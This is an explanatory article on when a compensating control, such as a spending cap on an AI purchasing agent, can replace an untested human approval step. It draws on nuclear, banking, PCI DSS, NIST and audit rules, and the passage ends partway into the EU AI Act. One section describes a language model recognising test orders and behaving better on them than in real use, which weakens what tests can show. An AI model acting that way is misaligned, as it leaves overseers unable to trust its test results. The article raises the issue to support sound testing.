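# Compensating controls for untested safety mechanisms: when one type of control can replace another

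## What is a compensating control?

A compensating control is a safeguard that an organisation uses in place of one that is missing, broken or unproven. Auditors and information-security specialists use the term. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, applies it to controls that an organisation uses "in lieu of" those in its standard sets and that give "equivalent or comparable protection". The same kind of substitution now comes up when companies use AI agents. An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that carries out a task by taking actions instead of only producing text for a person to act on.

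Suppose a company has a purchasing agent ready to start comparing suppliers, picking one and placing the order. The design includes an approval step, where each order waits until a manager allows or refuses it. But nobody has tested whether managers catch bad orders, such as duplicates or orders with an inflated price, a wrong part or a supplier that does not exist. A proper test would take weeks, and the launch date is close. Someone proposes a spending cap instead, so that the agent can start on Monday. The payment system would refuse any order that takes the month's total above a fixed sum.

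The example is an ordinary case, since IT and purchasing lead all corporate functions in how often they use AI, according to a Wharton report cited in PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't*. BCG's *Scaling Agentic AI in Tech Procurement* describes three ways companies run purchasing agents: the agent only recommends, it does the work while people approve significant decisions before they take effect, or it decides by itself. The company in the example designed its agent for human approval. If the cap replaces the approval step, the agent will decide by itself, up to a limit.

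### The basic terms

A control is any measure that makes a harm less likely, smaller, or quicker to detect and repair. The international vocabulary of risk management, which the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022) reproduces unchanged, is just as broad and covers processes, policies, devices and practices. It also includes a warning that controls do not always have the intended or assumed effect. Some definitions are narrower. NIST's *security control and privacy control* glossary entry includes the wording "measure that is modifying risk", which, read literally, would exclude an approval step that stops nothing. The broader usage is better here because a measure can have an owner and a budget and still change nothing.

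The original control is the one that another control replaces, or the one that nobody can yet rely on. In the example, the original control is the approval step, and the proposed compensating control is the cap, which is meant to give comparable protection.

Auditors compare controls by their control objectives. PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the US standard for auditing companies' controls over their financial reporting, treats a control objective as the specific target against which to judge whether a control is effective. "A manager looks at every order" describes a procedure, not an objective. The objective might be "the company pays only for things it needs, at fair prices, from real suppliers" or "the company never loses more in a month than it can afford". A cap does little for the first objective but serves the second well. Two people may therefore agree on every fact about the cap and still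 disagree about whether it can replace the approval step, because they disagree about what that step was for.

Residual risk is the risk that remains after accounting for the controls actually in force. It may include risk that nobody has identified, according to the Bureau of Indian Standards vocabulary, so a written figure for residual risk can be too low even when the arithmetic is right. Risk acceptance is a recorded decision by an authorised person to operate with a stated residual risk. The decision must be informed and, according to the glossary entry *Risk Acceptance* from OpenSSF, the Open Source Security Foundation, clearly documented. A company that never discusses a risk still carries it but has not accepted it in this sense.

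### Four things a control can do

Auditors usually sort controls by whether they act before an unwanted event (preventive controls) or after it (detective controls). The US Government Accountability Office's rulebook for federal agencies, *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), uses this division and tells managers to prioritize preventive controls.

A spending cap fits the division badly. It does not prevent bad purchases below the limit or detect them afterwards. It mainly limits how much the company can lose. The risk-management vocabulary lists changing the consequences of an event as a way to treat a risk, separate from changing its likelihood. With that distinction added, controls fall into four groups by what they do.

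- Controls that prevent make the harmful event less likely. A list of approved suppliers prevents orders to invented ones.
- Controls that detect bring a harmful event to light after it has happened, as when an accountant matches invoices against deliveries at the end of the month.
- Controls that limit hold down the size of the harm when it does happen. The spending cap belongs here.
- Controls that repair undo some or all of the harm. Examples are a right to cancel an order within 14 days, or an insurance policy that pays for fraud.

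Detection and repair depend on each other. GAO says a detective control is effective only if corrective action follows in time. For example, if the right to cancel an order expires on day 14, an accountant who finds a duplicate order on day 30 has helped the company very little.

A single measure can belong to more than one group. The approval step can prevent a bad order because the order waits for a decision, but only if a person looks at it and notices what is wrong. A cap prevents any single order larger than the whole limit. Whether another control can replace one of these measures depends on which effect the company was counting on.

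A compensating control often belongs to a different group from the control it replaces. *Compensating Controls*, guidance from the University of Florida, describes a single employee who takes cash payments, records the deposit and also does the reconciling. The normal safeguard is to divide those duties among several people, so that nobody can both take money and hide the loss. Where there are too few staff, a more senior person reviews the records in detail instead, which replaces prevention with detection. The university warns that this review usually comes after the transaction, and that investigating errors and recovering losses takes more resources than preventing them. It says the substitute should be a "last resort". GAO suggests similar measures to small agencies that cannot divide duties, such as extra levels of review, spot checks on randomly chosen transactions and periodic counts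 of assets.

The purchasing company's proposal also changes the type of control, from prevention to limitation. Detection finds individual bad transactions, though late, whereas a cap leaves bad purchases under the limit undiscovered and uncorrected.

### Why likelihood and size both matter

Risk depends on how likely a harm is and how large it would be. The PCAOB tells auditors to judge the severity of a faulty control by whether there is a reasonable possibility that an error gets through and how large the error could be. The simplest way to combine likelihood and size is to multiply them, which gives the expected loss, the company's average loss over many repetitions.

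The figures in this example are invented. With no control, there is a 10% chance each month that the agent makes one bad purchase of $50,000, so the expected loss is 0.10 × $50,000, or $5,000 a month. If the approval step stops four in five bad purchases, the chance of a loss falls to 2%, its size stays the same, and the expected loss falls to $1,000. If the company instead replaces the approval step with a spending cap of $10,000 a month, the agent can at worst spend the whole allowance in a bad month on things the company should not have bought. In that case, the chance of a loss stays at 10%, its size falls to $10,000, and the expected loss is again $1,000.

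| | Chance of a loss in a month | Size of the loss | Expected monthly loss | Chance of at least one loss in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 10% | $50,000 | $5,000 | 72% |
| Approval step that stops 80% | 2% | $50,000 | $1,000 | 22% |
| Cap of $10,000 a month | 10% | $10,000 | $1,000 | 72% |

(The last column assumes that one month's luck has no bearing on the next.)

The two controls have the same expected loss but leave the company with different risks. With the approval step, most years pass without any loss, but a bad month costs $50,000. With the cap, the company will probably lose money at least once a year but can never lose more than $10,000 in a month. A firm that could not pay its staff after losing $50,000 should prefer the cap. The approval step is better for a firm that could absorb that loss, but for which every bad order means a quarrel with a supplier or a stopped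 production line. Expected loss alone doesn't capture this difference, which is a reason to describe a risk by more than one number. In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) proposed defining risk as a "set of triplets", each consisting of a scenario, its likelihood and its consequences.

The example favours the cap because every bad purchase in it is large. In practice, small errors are often more common than large ones, as the PCAOB observes of errors in accounts, and a $10,000 cap would not stop frequent $400 mistakes.

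They also don't show how much the company knows about each control. The $1,000 for the approval step assumes that managers stop 80% of bad purchases, which nobody has measured. If they stop only 20%, the chance of a loss is 8% and the expected loss is $4,000. The $10,000 cap doesn't depend on anybody's attention, but it does depend on the payment system refusing orders as designed. An engineer can check that in an afternoon by sending some orders that are too large. Until someone does, the cap is also an untested mechanism.

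### Four situations that people confuse

"We can't rely on the approval step" may describe any of four situations, and they call for different responses.

The original control may be absent. For example, a company may never have built an approval step, or may have no one to staff it. The control's catch rate, the share of harmful actions reaching it that it stops, is then known to be zero.

The original control may be present but known to be broken. PCAOB distinguishes faults of design, where the control would miss its objective even if everybody followed it, from faults of operation, where the design is sound but people don't carry it out, or lack the authority or competence to do so. GAO adds faults of implementation, where the organisation has set up a sound design incorrectly. For example, an approval screen that shows the price but not the supplier's name has a fault of design. If the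 software sends requests to a mailbox that nobody reads, that is a fault of implementation. If a manager approves Friday's orders in one click without opening them, that is a fault of operation. In each case somebody has found the defect and can start fixing it, so the compensating control has an obvious end date, which is when the repair is shown to work.

The control may be present but untested, as it is at the purchasing company. Managers click to approve orders, but the share of bad orders they catch could be anywhere from zero to 100%. No defect has been found because nobody has looked for one. Organisations in this position tend to cite their clean record, but the PCAOB requires auditors to test a control directly and does not let them infer that it works from finding no errors in the accounts. The same reasoning applies to purchasing. Three months without a known bad order could mean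 that managers caught every one, that the agent made no mistakes, or that bad orders went through unnoticed.

Finally, somebody may have tested the control under conditions unlike those of use. Suppose that last year the company mixed fake bad orders into its human buyers' requests, and managers caught most of them. The agent sends ten times as many requests, each with a fluent justification. GAO warns that existing controls may not be effective under changed conditions, and here the volume, author and style of the requests have all changed. The old result is still some evidence, but nobody can say how much without a further test. Of the four situations, this is probably the easiest to mistake for a working control, because a test report gives the percentage of bad orders caught.

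Adding a cap removes no existing protection if the company has no approval step. But if the company replaces an untested step with a cap, it might be giving up a control that catches nine bad orders in ten, or one that catches none, and it does not know which. Switching the step off because it is unproven can therefore increase the risk. Keeping it and assuming that it works can leave the company with a risk far larger than the documented one.

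### Replacing, adding and accepting

Companies that install a cap sometimes keep the approval step too. If the approval step is removed, the cap is plainly a replacement. If both stay, the cap's role depends on which control the company relies on when it judges that the agent is safe enough to start. The cap is a compensating control if the company would let the agent start with the cap alone, giving no credit to the approval step for any bad orders that managers might catch. But if the company judges the risk tolerable only because it expects managers to stop most of the bad orders and the cap to contain the rest, the cap is a further layer. The company then still relies heavily on the untested approval step, so the cap has not compensated for the missing test.

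The company could also start the agent with only the untested approval step. That is risk acceptance with no replacement control. Under the Bureau of Indian Standards vocabulary, an organisation may accept a risk without treating it, as long as the decision is informed and someone keeps monitoring the risk. Or the company could hold the agent back until the test is done, which is risk avoidance in the same vocabulary. Using a replacement control still requires risk acceptance, because a cap leaves a residual risk, up to $10,000 a month in the example, and someone with the authority to accept that risk has to agree to it.

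The level of the cap often determines which of these a company has chosen. If the purchasing department spends $200,000 in a normal month and the company sets the agent's cap at $1 million so that it never interferes with purchasing, the cap will allow almost anything the agent is likely to do. The company has then accepted nearly all of the original risk, whatever it calls the cap.

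## How far can a safety mechanism be trusted before it has been tested?

If the purchasing company keeps its approval step, it has to decide how much protection to expect from managers whose catch rate nobody has measured. Nuclear power plant operators face a similar decision when they discover they have missed a required safety test, and in the United States they follow a written rule.

### The US rule on missed nuclear tests

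The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses nuclear power plants. Each licence sets conditions for running the reactor, for example that a certain pump is operable (able to do its safety job). It also requires tests at fixed intervals to check that those conditions are met. The NRC calls each required test a surveillance requirement (SR).

Skay (2002), in *Calvert Cliffs Nuclear Power Plant, Unit Nos. 1 and 2*, explained that most of the tests are for standby systems, which have to work only in an accident. Normal operation does not depend on such a system, so a fault can stay hidden until the next test. A fault in an approval step can also stay hidden when bad orders are rare.

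NRC's *Standard Technical Specifications* (2021), the model text for Westinghouse plants, sets out what happens when an operator misses a test:

1. Under SR 3.0.1, a plant that does not perform a test on time has failed to meet the operating condition, even if the equipment is in perfect order. The operator must then take the actions that the licence prescribes, which can go as far as shutting down the reactor.
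2. SR 3.0.3 lets the operator put off that declaration. The delay starts when the operator discovers the omission and lasts up to 24 hours or up to one test interval, whichever is greater. For a test due every 12 hours the limit is 24 hours, and for a test due every 92 days it is 92 days.
3. The operator may use the delay only with "a reasonable expectation" that the equipment will pass.
4. If the delay exceeds 24 hours, the operator must evaluate the risk and manage it.
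5. If the delay runs out before the operator performs the test, or if the equipment fails it, the operator must immediately declare the condition not met.

The NRC allows the delay only so that the operator can perform the test. The delay does not apply to equipment the operator knows is broken.

The delay dates from NRC's *Sections 3.0 and 4.0 of the Standard Technical Specifications (STS)* (1987), a letter to reactor operators better known as Generic Letter 87-09. Plants had been facing unnecessary shutdowns because of missed tests. NRC staff called it "overly conservative" to assume that untested equipment does not work, since the "vast majority" of tests show that it does. They considered 24 hours an acceptable time to complete a missed test.

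For years the limit was 24 hours or one test interval, whichever was less. According to Skay, the staff had chosen 24 hours by engineering judgment because they lacked the tools to set a delay for each case. By 2002 a separate regulation required plants to assess the risk of their maintenance work, so the staff allowed the longer delay and added the risk evaluation. They also noted that operators miss only a very small fraction of tests. Operators still had to perform a missed test at the first reasonable opportunity and could not use the delay as an "operational convenience" to extend the time between tests.

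### Tests that nobody has ever performed

Equipment with an overdue test has usually passed that test before, whereas the purchasing company's approval step has never passed one. The closest nuclear parallel is in NRC's *Applicability of SR 3.0.3 to SRs that Have Never Been Performed* (2009), a case study about operators who discover that a required test, or part of one, was never performed.

According to the case study, the operator may still use the delay if it has a reasonable expectation that the equipment works and would pass the test. This standard comes from earlier NRC guidance on deteriorated equipment. The evidence should give "a high degree of confidence", but not absolute assurance. If the operator loses that expectation during the delay, it must declare the equipment inoperable.

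The example is a contact in a relay, an electrically operated switch. Nobody has tested this contact in the required way, but there are test results for the adjacent contacts, which are physically connected to it. If those tests or other indications would have revealed a fault in the untested contact, the operator may reasonably expect it to work.

The case study probably states the industry's position rather than an NRC ruling. NRC's *01/28-29/2009 Meeting Summary, 2009 Category 2 Meeting with the TSTF* (2009) lists the case study among the papers from a meeting with the Technical Specifications Task Force, a joint body of the plant owners' groups. Three months before that meeting, Yates, Messina and colleagues sent the NRC a task force proposal, *Revise SR 3.0.3 to Address SRs that Cannot be Performed* (2008), that gave the same example in nearly the same words and described the passage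 as "existing industry guidance".

Part of a later task-force proposal, TSTF-529, dealt with tests that operators had not performed for an extended period. *Summary of October 16, 2012, Public Meeting* (Honcharik, 2013) records that NRC staff accepted that part for review, but the meeting made no final decisions. By 2021, the NRC's model text required a reasonable expectation for every missed test, unlike the version quoted in the 2009 case study. Neither SR 3.0.1 nor SR 3.0.3 mentions tests that have never been performed, so the standard now has firmer authority than its extension to the relay contact.

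The standard treats the purchasing company's cap differently from its approval step. Suppose the payment system has refused over-limit purchases on staff cards for years, and the same code will enforce the agent's cap. The card refusals are then like the tests on the adjacent contacts, because they would probably have revealed a fault in the shared code. The company has no comparable evidence about its managers. An engineer can confirm that an order waits until somebody approves it, but that is no evidence that the approver will notice an inflated price.

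### Why the presumption does not carry over to a new AI safeguard

In 1987 the NRC argued that an overdue test of plant equipment would probably end in a pass, because nearly all such tests do. The equipment has usually passed before, so the only question is whether it has broken since. A new safeguard for an AI agent has neither kind of record. There is no long series of tests on managers reviewing this agent's orders, and nobody has ever shown that the approval step works.

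Nuclear plants also have other equipment to fall back on. Yates and colleagues defended longer delays partly by arguing that parallel systems can usually do the job of the untested one. If the purchasing company's managers miss a bad order, nothing else will stop it unless the company adds another control.

The reason for the missing test matters too. NRC staff accepted the longer delay for tests that operators had missed unintentionally, but ruled it out for operational convenience. The purchasing company knows that it has not tested its managers and is considering starting anyway to meet a launch date, which is much closer to operational convenience.

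The nuclear practice fits the company better when it deals with tests that are impossible until the plant is running. The case study quotes the NRC's explanation of SR 3.0.1, which describes a pump turbine that needs steam at more than 800 pounds per square inch for its test after maintenance. The operator may start the plant without that result if it has completed every other suitable test and has no other reason to think that the pump would fail. Similarly, the company can't observe how managers cope with the agent's real workload until the agent sends real orders, so it has a case for a limited start. But it would first have to do the tests that don't need a live agent, such as putting fake bad orders into the managers' queue.

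### How much a number of tests can show

Under a plant's licence, equipment is either operable or inoperable. A company estimating its own risk can also use a probability between 0 and 1 that the equipment will work, and probability theory shows which values a given number of tests will support.

Let *p* be the chance that a safeguard fails to catch a harmful action, so its catch rate is 1 − *p*. The record of similar safeguards, if there is one, gives a starting estimate of *p*. For example, if comparable pumps passed 990 of their last 1,000 tests (an invented figure), a pump with an overdue test has about a 1% chance of failing.

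A safeguard with no such record needs another starting point. A common choice is the uniform prior, which treats every value of *p* from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The average of those values is 1/2, so the expected failure probability before any test is 50%. After *n* tests without a failure, values of *p* that made such a run unlikely count for less. The chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and weighting each value of *p* by that chance gives a new average:

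expected failure probability = ∫ *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p* ÷ ∫ (1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p* = 1/(*n* + 2)

(Both integrals run from 0 to 1.)

The starting figure of 50% only expresses ignorance and isn't based on any observation of the safeguard. Someone with good reason to distrust the managers could start higher. The choice matters much less after a few dozen tests.

A cautious company will also want to know how bad the safeguard could be despite a clean result. The usual measure is the 95% upper bound, the failure probability *p* at which *n* tests would have only a 5% chance of all passing. It solves (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is close to 3/*n* once *n* is reasonably large.

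| Tests, all without a failure | Expected failure probability, 1/(*n* + 2) | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | none |
| 1 | 33% | 95% |
| 10 | 8.3% | 26% |
| 59 | 1.6% | 5% |
| 299 | 0.3% | 1% |

If managers stop all of 59 fake bad orders, the company has good grounds to think they miss no more than 5%. It would need 299 fake orders without a miss to support a limit of 1%. Testing just ten might take an afternoon, and if managers stopped them all, the expected failure probability would fall from 50% to about 8%, although a true rate as high as 26% would remain plausible. A short test is therefore worth running even though a full one may take weeks.

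People reviewing orders will probably miss some. With *k* misses in *n* tests, the formula for the expected failure probability becomes (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2). If managers miss 4 of 20 fake orders, the expected failure probability is 5/22, or 23%, and the 95% upper bound is about 40%. So managers who catch 80% in this test, the rate assumed for the approval step in the earlier example, could have a true catch rate of only 60%.

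The formulas also require the tests to be independent. Fifty-nine copies of the same duplicate order are closer to one test than to 59. Even 59 different duplicates don't show whether a manager can spot invented suppliers, since someone who is good at catching one kind of bad order may miss another. If the company wants a 5% bound for each of the four kinds of bad order in the example (duplicates, inflated prices, wrong parts and invented suppliers), it needs 59 clean tests of each, or 236 in all.

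### Wearing out and being wrong from the start

Engineers use a different formula for standby equipment that worked when last tested but may have broken unnoticed since. Suppose a device breaks at a constant rate *λ*, and technicians test it at intervals of length *T* and repair any fault they find. At time *t* after a test, the chance that the device has broken is about *λt* when *λt* is small. This chance rises from zero just after one test to about *λT* just before the next, so it averages about *λT*/2 over the interval.

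A pump that breaks on average once in 100 months and is tested every three months is out of order about 0.01 × 3 ÷ 2 = 1.5% of the time. If the operator misses one test, the interval doubles to six months and the pump is out of order about 3% of the time. Yates and colleagues proposed the same kind of adjustment for delayed tests, raising the failure probability in proportion to the time between tests. When they doubled the failure probabilities, only a few plant components had a significant effect on overall risk.

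That calculation shows why a late test may be tolerable, but it applies only to a device that worked at time zero. A wrongly built device has a 100% chance of failure from time zero onward. If *d* is the chance of such a defect, the average failure probability is about *d* + *λT*/2 when both terms are small. *d* is close to zero for a pump that has passed tests for years, but it may be much larger than the wear term for an approval step that nobody has tested, and the wear formula can't be used to estimate it.

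An approval screen that leaves out the supplier's name is useless against invented suppliers from its first day. Monthly checks that the approve and refuse buttons work will not reveal the problem, but one fake order from an invented supplier probably would. A safeguard that never works will fail its first proper test, while one that misses 5% of bad orders still has about a 5% chance of passing 59 tests in a row. The first test against each kind of harm is therefore far more useful than its effect on the averages suggests.

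### Tests that a model can recognise

Every figure in the table depends on the safeguard failing as often in real use as in tests. The two rates can differ if a language model detects that it is being tested and behaves differently as a result. This applies to both the agent and any safeguard that is itself a language model, such as a second model that reviews the agent's orders before a manager sees them.

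Suppose the reviewing model stops every fake order it recognises as fake, but is less reliable with orders it does not recognise as fake. Testers send it 299 fake orders, and it stops them all. If it recognised none of them, the result supports an upper bound of 1% on its failure rate in real use. If it recognised four in five, only about 60 of the orders tested how it handles those it does not recognise as fake, and the bound rises to about 5%. More generally, if the model recognises a share *r* of *n* test orders, the bound is about 3/((1 − *r*)*n*) instead of 3/*n*. If it recognises all of them, the tests set no bound on its failure rate in real use.

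A test still has some value when the model recognises it as a test. A pass shows that the model can spot the bad order, but not that it will do so in ordinary use. A failure is strong evidence of a defect, because the model got the order wrong even under conditions that favoured good behaviour.

Testers rarely know *r*. They can count the cases in which the model's output mentions a suspected test, but the model may recognise other tests without mentioning them. They can also make the fake orders harder to recognise by copying the format, prices and timing of real ones and sending them through the live queue. If the model does worse on these than on obviously artificial orders, the artificial ones overstated its performance. Equal results are harder to interpret, since the model may have recognised both sets.

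People can react in the same way, and managers who know that fake orders are coming this week will read more carefully. The spending cap is easier to test in this respect, because the payment system compares the amount of every order, test or real, with the sum left in the month's allowance. The engineer still has to run the test on the live payment system, because a separate test copy may have different settings.

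### Using a bank model before validation

US bank regulators have published advice on a situation like the purchasing company's. The Federal Reserve and two other agencies issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, also known as SR 26-2, on April 17, 2026. (Here "SR" does not refer to the NRC's surveillance requirements.) The guidance covers the statistical models that banks use to estimate values and predict events. A bank normally validates a model before first using it, by checking that it performs as expected and finding out where it is unreliable. The agencies accept that a bank may have to use a model before validating it, for example because of an urgent business need.

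In that case, the agencies advise the bank to pay more attention to the model's limitations and to tell the relevant people about them. They also advise it to choose suitable controls, such as limits on the model's use and closer monitoring of its performance. For example, a bank with an unvalidated lending model might cap the total amount it lends on the model's advice and compare the model's predictions with actual repayments every week. The cap would limit the damage from a bad model, and the monitoring would help reveal whether the model was bad. The purchasing company's proposal includes a cap but no monitoring, so the company could operate for a year without learning anything about the approval step.

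A bank discovers many of a model's limitations through validation, so before validation it can warn people only about the weaknesses it already suspects. Limiting the model's use also reduces losses from weaknesses that nobody has thought of.

SR 26-2 is looser than the nuclear rule. The agencies do not ask for a reasonable expectation that the model will pass, and they set no deadline for the bank to finish validating it. The guidance is also not binding. The agencies will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they may still act against unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk. They expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

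SR 26-2 also excludes generative and agentic AI, which the agencies call "novel and rapidly evolving". They leave each bank to work out suitable controls for those systems through its own risk management. The accompanying bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, *Model Risk Management* (2026), withdrew the office's 2011 guidance on model risk management and announced a plan to ask for information on how banks use AI, including AI agents. A bank that puts a spending limit on an untested purchasing agent may be following the reasoning of SR 26-2, but it can't cite the guidance as authority.

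## What do standards and AI rules require before one control may replace another?

The bank guidance recommends limits and monitoring for an unvalidated model, but it has no test of whether they protect the bank as well as validation would have. The rules for payment-card data, US federal computer systems and company audits each contain such a test. These rules were written for other purposes, but the purchasing company can use them to find the gaps in its proposal.

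### Payment-card data

Shops, payment processors and other organisations that handle card data follow the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (PCI DSS, 2024). The card brands and the banks that process merchants' payments decide who must comply.

Under PCI DSS, an organisation may use a compensating control only if it cannot meet a requirement as written because of "legitimate and documented technical or business constraints". Appendix B lists the conditions that the control must then satisfy:

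1. It must meet the "intent and rigor" of the original requirement.
2. It must provide a "similar level of defense", enough to offset the risk that the requirement addresses.
3. It must go "above and beyond" the other requirements in the standard.
4. It must address the additional risk that comes from not following the requirement.
5. It must work now and in the future. It "cannot address a requirement that was missed in the past".

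The council explains "above and beyond" with an example about passwords. Administrators who log in over a network must send their passwords encrypted. An organisation that can't do this is not allowed to substitute complex passwords and lockouts after failed guesses, because PCI DSS already requires both and an eavesdropper can read an unencrypted password however complex it is.

The purchasing company's cap could have the same two faults. If the payment system already limits what each department spends in a month, a cap on the agent at the same level adds nothing. A lower cap would add some protection, but it wouldn't expose an invented supplier.

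In another of the council's examples of what an acceptable substitute might look like, a business has software with a flaw that attackers can reach over the network, and the vendor has not yet released a fix. The business could isolate that part of its network, let only the devices that need the software connect to it, and monitor all traffic to the weak point. The example includes all three measures, which together prevent attacks, limit how far an attacker can get and detect attempts. The company with the purchasing agent has proposed only the cap, while a comparable package might also include a list of approved suppliers and a daily check of orders against what staff asked for.

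The PCI DSS conditions compare the substitute with the original requirement as the council intended it, so poor performance by the original control doesn't lower the standard for its replacement. The company therefore can't satisfy PCI DSS by arguing that its managers, whose approval step is untested, probably catch few bad orders and that the cap only has to do as well as they do. It can fairly use that comparison to judge whether the cap would leave it better off than it is today.

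The council says organisations can find what a requirement is for in the objective or purpose printed beside it. The purchasing company has no such text for its approval step and would have to write its own. If it writes the objective after choosing the cap, it will be tempted to write one that the cap already meets.

The rule about the past also distinguishes a replacement control from a late test. When a nuclear plant tests a pump late and the pump passes, the result suggests that the pump was working all along. But suppose the agent ran throughout October while the responsible manager was on leave and nobody reviewed its orders. A cap installed in November neither limits those orders nor shows that they were sound, so somebody still has to check them.

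A PCI DSS assessor must evaluate every compensating control again each year, and the organisation must keep the control effective between assessments. The council warns that whether a control works depends on its configuration, its environment and the other controls around it, so a company can't simply copy a substitute that an assessor accepted elsewhere. A substitute can also become inadequate as the company's own circumstances change. For example, a $10,000 cap that suits an agent buying stationery may be useless a year later, when the agent buys machine parts and managers have raised the limit several times to keep production going.

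### Constraint or choice

Appendix B doesn't define a legitimate business constraint, and it mentions neither cost nor deadlines, so the purchasing company would have to persuade an assessor that its launch date qualifies. The company would probably struggle, because it could test its managers by waiting a few weeks.

PCI DSS allows compensating controls for organisations that cannot follow a requirement because of a constraint. Organisations that could follow the requirement but prefer to achieve its objective in another way can use a separate route, the customized approach. *PCI SSC Publishes New Guidance on Compensating Controls and the Customized Approach*, a June 2026 announcement from the PCI Security Standards Council, calls the two options "often misunderstood".

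An organisation that chooses the customized approach takes on a heavier burden of proof. It must analyse the risk, test each customized control to prove that it works, and keep evidence that it continues to work. The assessor then designs and carries out separate tests. If a customized control falls short of the objective, the organisation can't use a compensating control to make up the difference under the standard. It may, however, use a compensating control for some parts of its system and the customized approach for others.

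The purchasing company appears to be choosing not to test its managers rather than facing a constraint that prevents it. Under the customized approach, it could skip that test only if it tested the cap instead. The cap would probably pass if the objective were only to limit monthly spending, but it would fail if the objective were to buy only from real suppliers, because it wouldn't stop a tester's $400 order from an invented one.

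The council recommends the customized approach only for organisations with robust risk management and the staff to design, test and maintain their own controls. Organisations that assess themselves by questionnaire can't use it unless they bring in a qualified assessor. It is also unavailable for some requirements, such as one in a supplementary part of PCI DSS to review, at least every six months, who has access to which systems. An organisation can't replace that review with its own control merely because it prefers to.

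Whichever option an organisation uses, an assessor who helped design or implement a control is not allowed to assess it. The purchasing company could apply the same rule without hiring anyone. The engineer who built the cap can show that it blocks large orders, but somebody else should decide whether it can adequately replace managers' approval. That person should preferably not be the head of purchasing, who wants the agent running by Monday.

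### US federal computer systems

NIST allows more reasons for a substitution and leaves more of the judgement to the organisation. NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020) gives US federal agencies three baselines, or minimum sets of security controls, for systems where a failure would have a low, moderate or high impact. Agencies then adjust the baseline to their circumstances. NIST calls this tailoring, and it includes the use of compensating controls.

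An agency that wants to use a compensating control first looks for a suitable one in NIST's catalogue. If it finds none, it may take one from another source. It must explain why it could not implement the baseline control and how the substitute satisfies the same security or privacy requirement. It must also assess and accept the risks of the substitute.

Cost can be a valid reason to use a compensating control. According to NIST, organisations often do so because the baseline control is technically infeasible, is not cost-effective or would interfere with their work. NIST also lists schedule among the factors organisations weigh when choosing controls, so the purchasing company could legitimately cite its launch date. But it would still have to show that the cap gives comparable protection, because NIST does not let organisations remove controls arbitrarily or use substitutes to avoid complying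 with requirements. Agencies also may not remove controls that federal law, regulation or policy requires.

In one of NIST's examples, a small organisation that can't divide sensitive duties among several people may instead use more frequent auditing, targeted training or stricter staff screening. NIST presents this as an ordinary option, whereas the University of Florida called a similar substitution a last resort.

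Auditing replaces prevention with detection, so NIST evidently doesn't require the substitute to work the same way as the original. How comparable the protection is depends on how often audits happen. Suppose an employee takes $500 a week and any audit would reveal it. With one audit a year, the employee could take $26,000 before anyone noticed. Monthly audits would reduce that to about $2,200, and weekly audits to $500. If the auditor misses half of such thefts, the average loss will be larger, and the organisation needs to know that before it calls the protection comparable.

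The purchasing company could follow this example by having an accountant examine a sample of the agent's orders every week. The cap would limit the loss, and the accountant would find some of the bad orders that the cap lets through. NIST notes that one baseline control may need more than one substitute.

NIST sets no measure of "comparable". The organisation makes the comparison itself, and its own officials approve the result. This lets it use a sensible solution that the baseline does not cover, but an organisation under pressure to launch can also accept a weak argument from its own staff. That is harder under PCI DSS, where an assessor who had no part in designing the control has to agree.

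### Company accounts

PCAOB rules cover compensating controls for cases where an auditor has found a fault in a company's controls over financial reporting and must decide how serious it is. The most serious kind of fault is a material weakness, which means there is a reasonable possibility that the company will fail to prevent or promptly detect a material misstatement (an error in the accounts large enough to matter to investors). A company with even one material weakness can't describe its controls over financial reporting as effective.

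A second control may make a fault in the first less serious, but paragraph .68 of AS 2201 requires the second control to work at "a level of precision that would prevent or detect a misstatement" of material size.

Suppose that errors of $500,000 or more would be material for a company with 20 departments. Its invoice checks are faulty, but the finance director compares each department's monthly spending with its budget and questions any difference above $50,000. The director would notice a single error of $500,000, but would not question errors just below $50,000 in every department, which would add up to nearly $1 million in one month. An auditor therefore has to consider both the size of error that triggers a question and how smaller errors could add up.

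A tight spending cap might pass this test. A cap of $10,000 a month would limit the purchasing agent to $120,000 a year. Even if the agent spent all of that on invented suppliers and the company recorded every purchase as real, the error would be well below $500,000. The auditor would still have to consider faults elsewhere that affect the same accounts, because several small weaknesses can together amount to a material one. The cap limits only spending that goes through the payment system. If the agent could sign contracts that nobody entered in that system, the company might owe far more than its accounts showed.

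The PCAOB's test covers whether the company's accounts are reliable, not whether the agent buys well. If the company pays twice the market price for a part and records what it paid, its accounts are correct even though it has wasted money. Managers approve orders partly to avoid such waste, so an auditor's acceptance of the cap doesn't show that the company can do without their approval.

The standards also differ in what happens once a substitute is accepted. An organisation with a valid compensating control counts as meeting the PCI DSS requirement. In an audit, the original fault still counts as a fault. The auditor may judge it less severe because of the compensating control, but must report it to management in writing. The audit practice is safer for an untested approval step, because the missing test stays on record.

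| | PCI Security Standards Council | NIST | PCAOB |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as equivalent? | Same intent and rigour, with a similar level of defence | Comparable protection, with no set measure | Enough precision to prevent or detect a material error in the accounts |
| Who checks? | An assessor, every year | The organisation's own officials | The company's outside auditor |
| Is cost or convenience a valid reason? | Only a legitimate, documented constraint; the standard does not mention cost | Cost can be; avoiding a requirement cannot | The reason makes no difference, only the effect |

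The $10,000 cap would probably fail the PCI DSS test as a replacement for managers' approval, but it could pass the audit test. Under NIST's approach, whether the cap was acceptable would depend on how the company's own officials defined the protection they needed.

### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

These tests apply when a rule or baseline requires the original control. The purchasing company designed its approval step itself, so it can drop that step. Federal agencies have similar freedom over dual authorization, a strong form of approval in which two people must approve an action. It is in NIST's catalogue but in none of the three security baselines, even the one for high-impact systems.

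The EU's AI Act limits that freedom for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14(1), as reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them "effectively" while they are in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

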